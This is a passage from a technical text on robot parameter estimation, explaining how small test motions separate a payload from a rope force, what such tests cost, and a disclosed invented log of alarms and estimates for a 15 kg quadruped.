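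A test motion can distinguish the 9 kg payload from the 88 N rope in the earlier example, which look the same at rest. If the robot oscillates its body vertically with an amplitude of 1 cm at 2 Hz, its peak acceleration is about 1.6 m/s². The force from the payload then varies by 14 N above and below its resting value, while the force from a rope under steady tension stays constant. If each force reading has a noise of 10 N, 100 readings over two seconds measure this variation to within about 1.4 N, which is easily precise enough to tell the two apart.

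A test motion half as large disturbs the robot less but takes four times as long to reach the same relative precision. Test motions also shake cameras and cargo, use energy and interrupt work. Measuring friction is riskier because the robot has to come close to slipping. Test motions make sense only when the robot is in a safe place and the other signals are inconclusive.

The estimator's training data must include motions similar to the test, or the test itself may look abnormal. For the crane, Beddow and colleagues generated training data with random commands, smooth oscillations and periods without motion, so a small oscillation would have resembled motions in that data.

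### A log of one robot

All the numbers in this log are invented. The robot is a 15 kg quadruped. Its policy was trained with up to 3 kg of added mass and motor strengths from 0.8 to 1.2, and its estimator was trained on wider ranges. Each residual score is a ten-second average, measured in standard deviations from normal, with an alarm threshold of 4.

| Time | Event | Fixed residual | Adaptive residual | Estimated load | Estimated knee strength | Alarms |
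|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | walks normally | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 kg | 1.00 | none |
| 10:20 | carries 2 kg | 9.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 kg | 0.99 | fixed |
| 13:10 | load removed, knee motor at 85% | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 kg | 0.86 | fixed |
| 13:40 | knee motor at 70% | 8.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 kg | 0.72 | fixed, range |
| 15:00 | motor replaced, walks on foam | 6.3 | 4.9 | 1.1 kg | 0.94 | fixed, adaptive |
| 15:05 | stands on foam | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 kg | 1.00 | none |
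| 15:06 | makes a test motion on foam | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 kg | 0.98 | fixed, adaptive |

The same alarm sounds for the 2 kg load at 10:20 and the weakened knee at 13:10, but a different parameter estimate changes in each case. The operator knows that nobody touched the knee, and so has enough reason to inspect the motor half an hour before it leaves the training range. With a latent estimate and no decoder, the operator would see only that something had changed.

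On foam, the load estimate rises by about 1 kg but doesn't account for the softer footfalls, so the adaptive residual stays above its threshold. Both residuals return to normal when the robot stands still.

For the test at 15:06, the robot moves its body up and down by 1 cm, twice a second. If the foam compresses by 1 cm for every 40 N under each foot, it sinks and rebounds as the body moves. Ignoring damping, the body then accelerates about 17% more than the leg movement alone would produce. With the feet planted on a hard floor, no change in load or motor strength could cause this difference, so an adaptive predictor that includes the accelerometer reading can't remove the resulting prediction error by adjusting its estimates.
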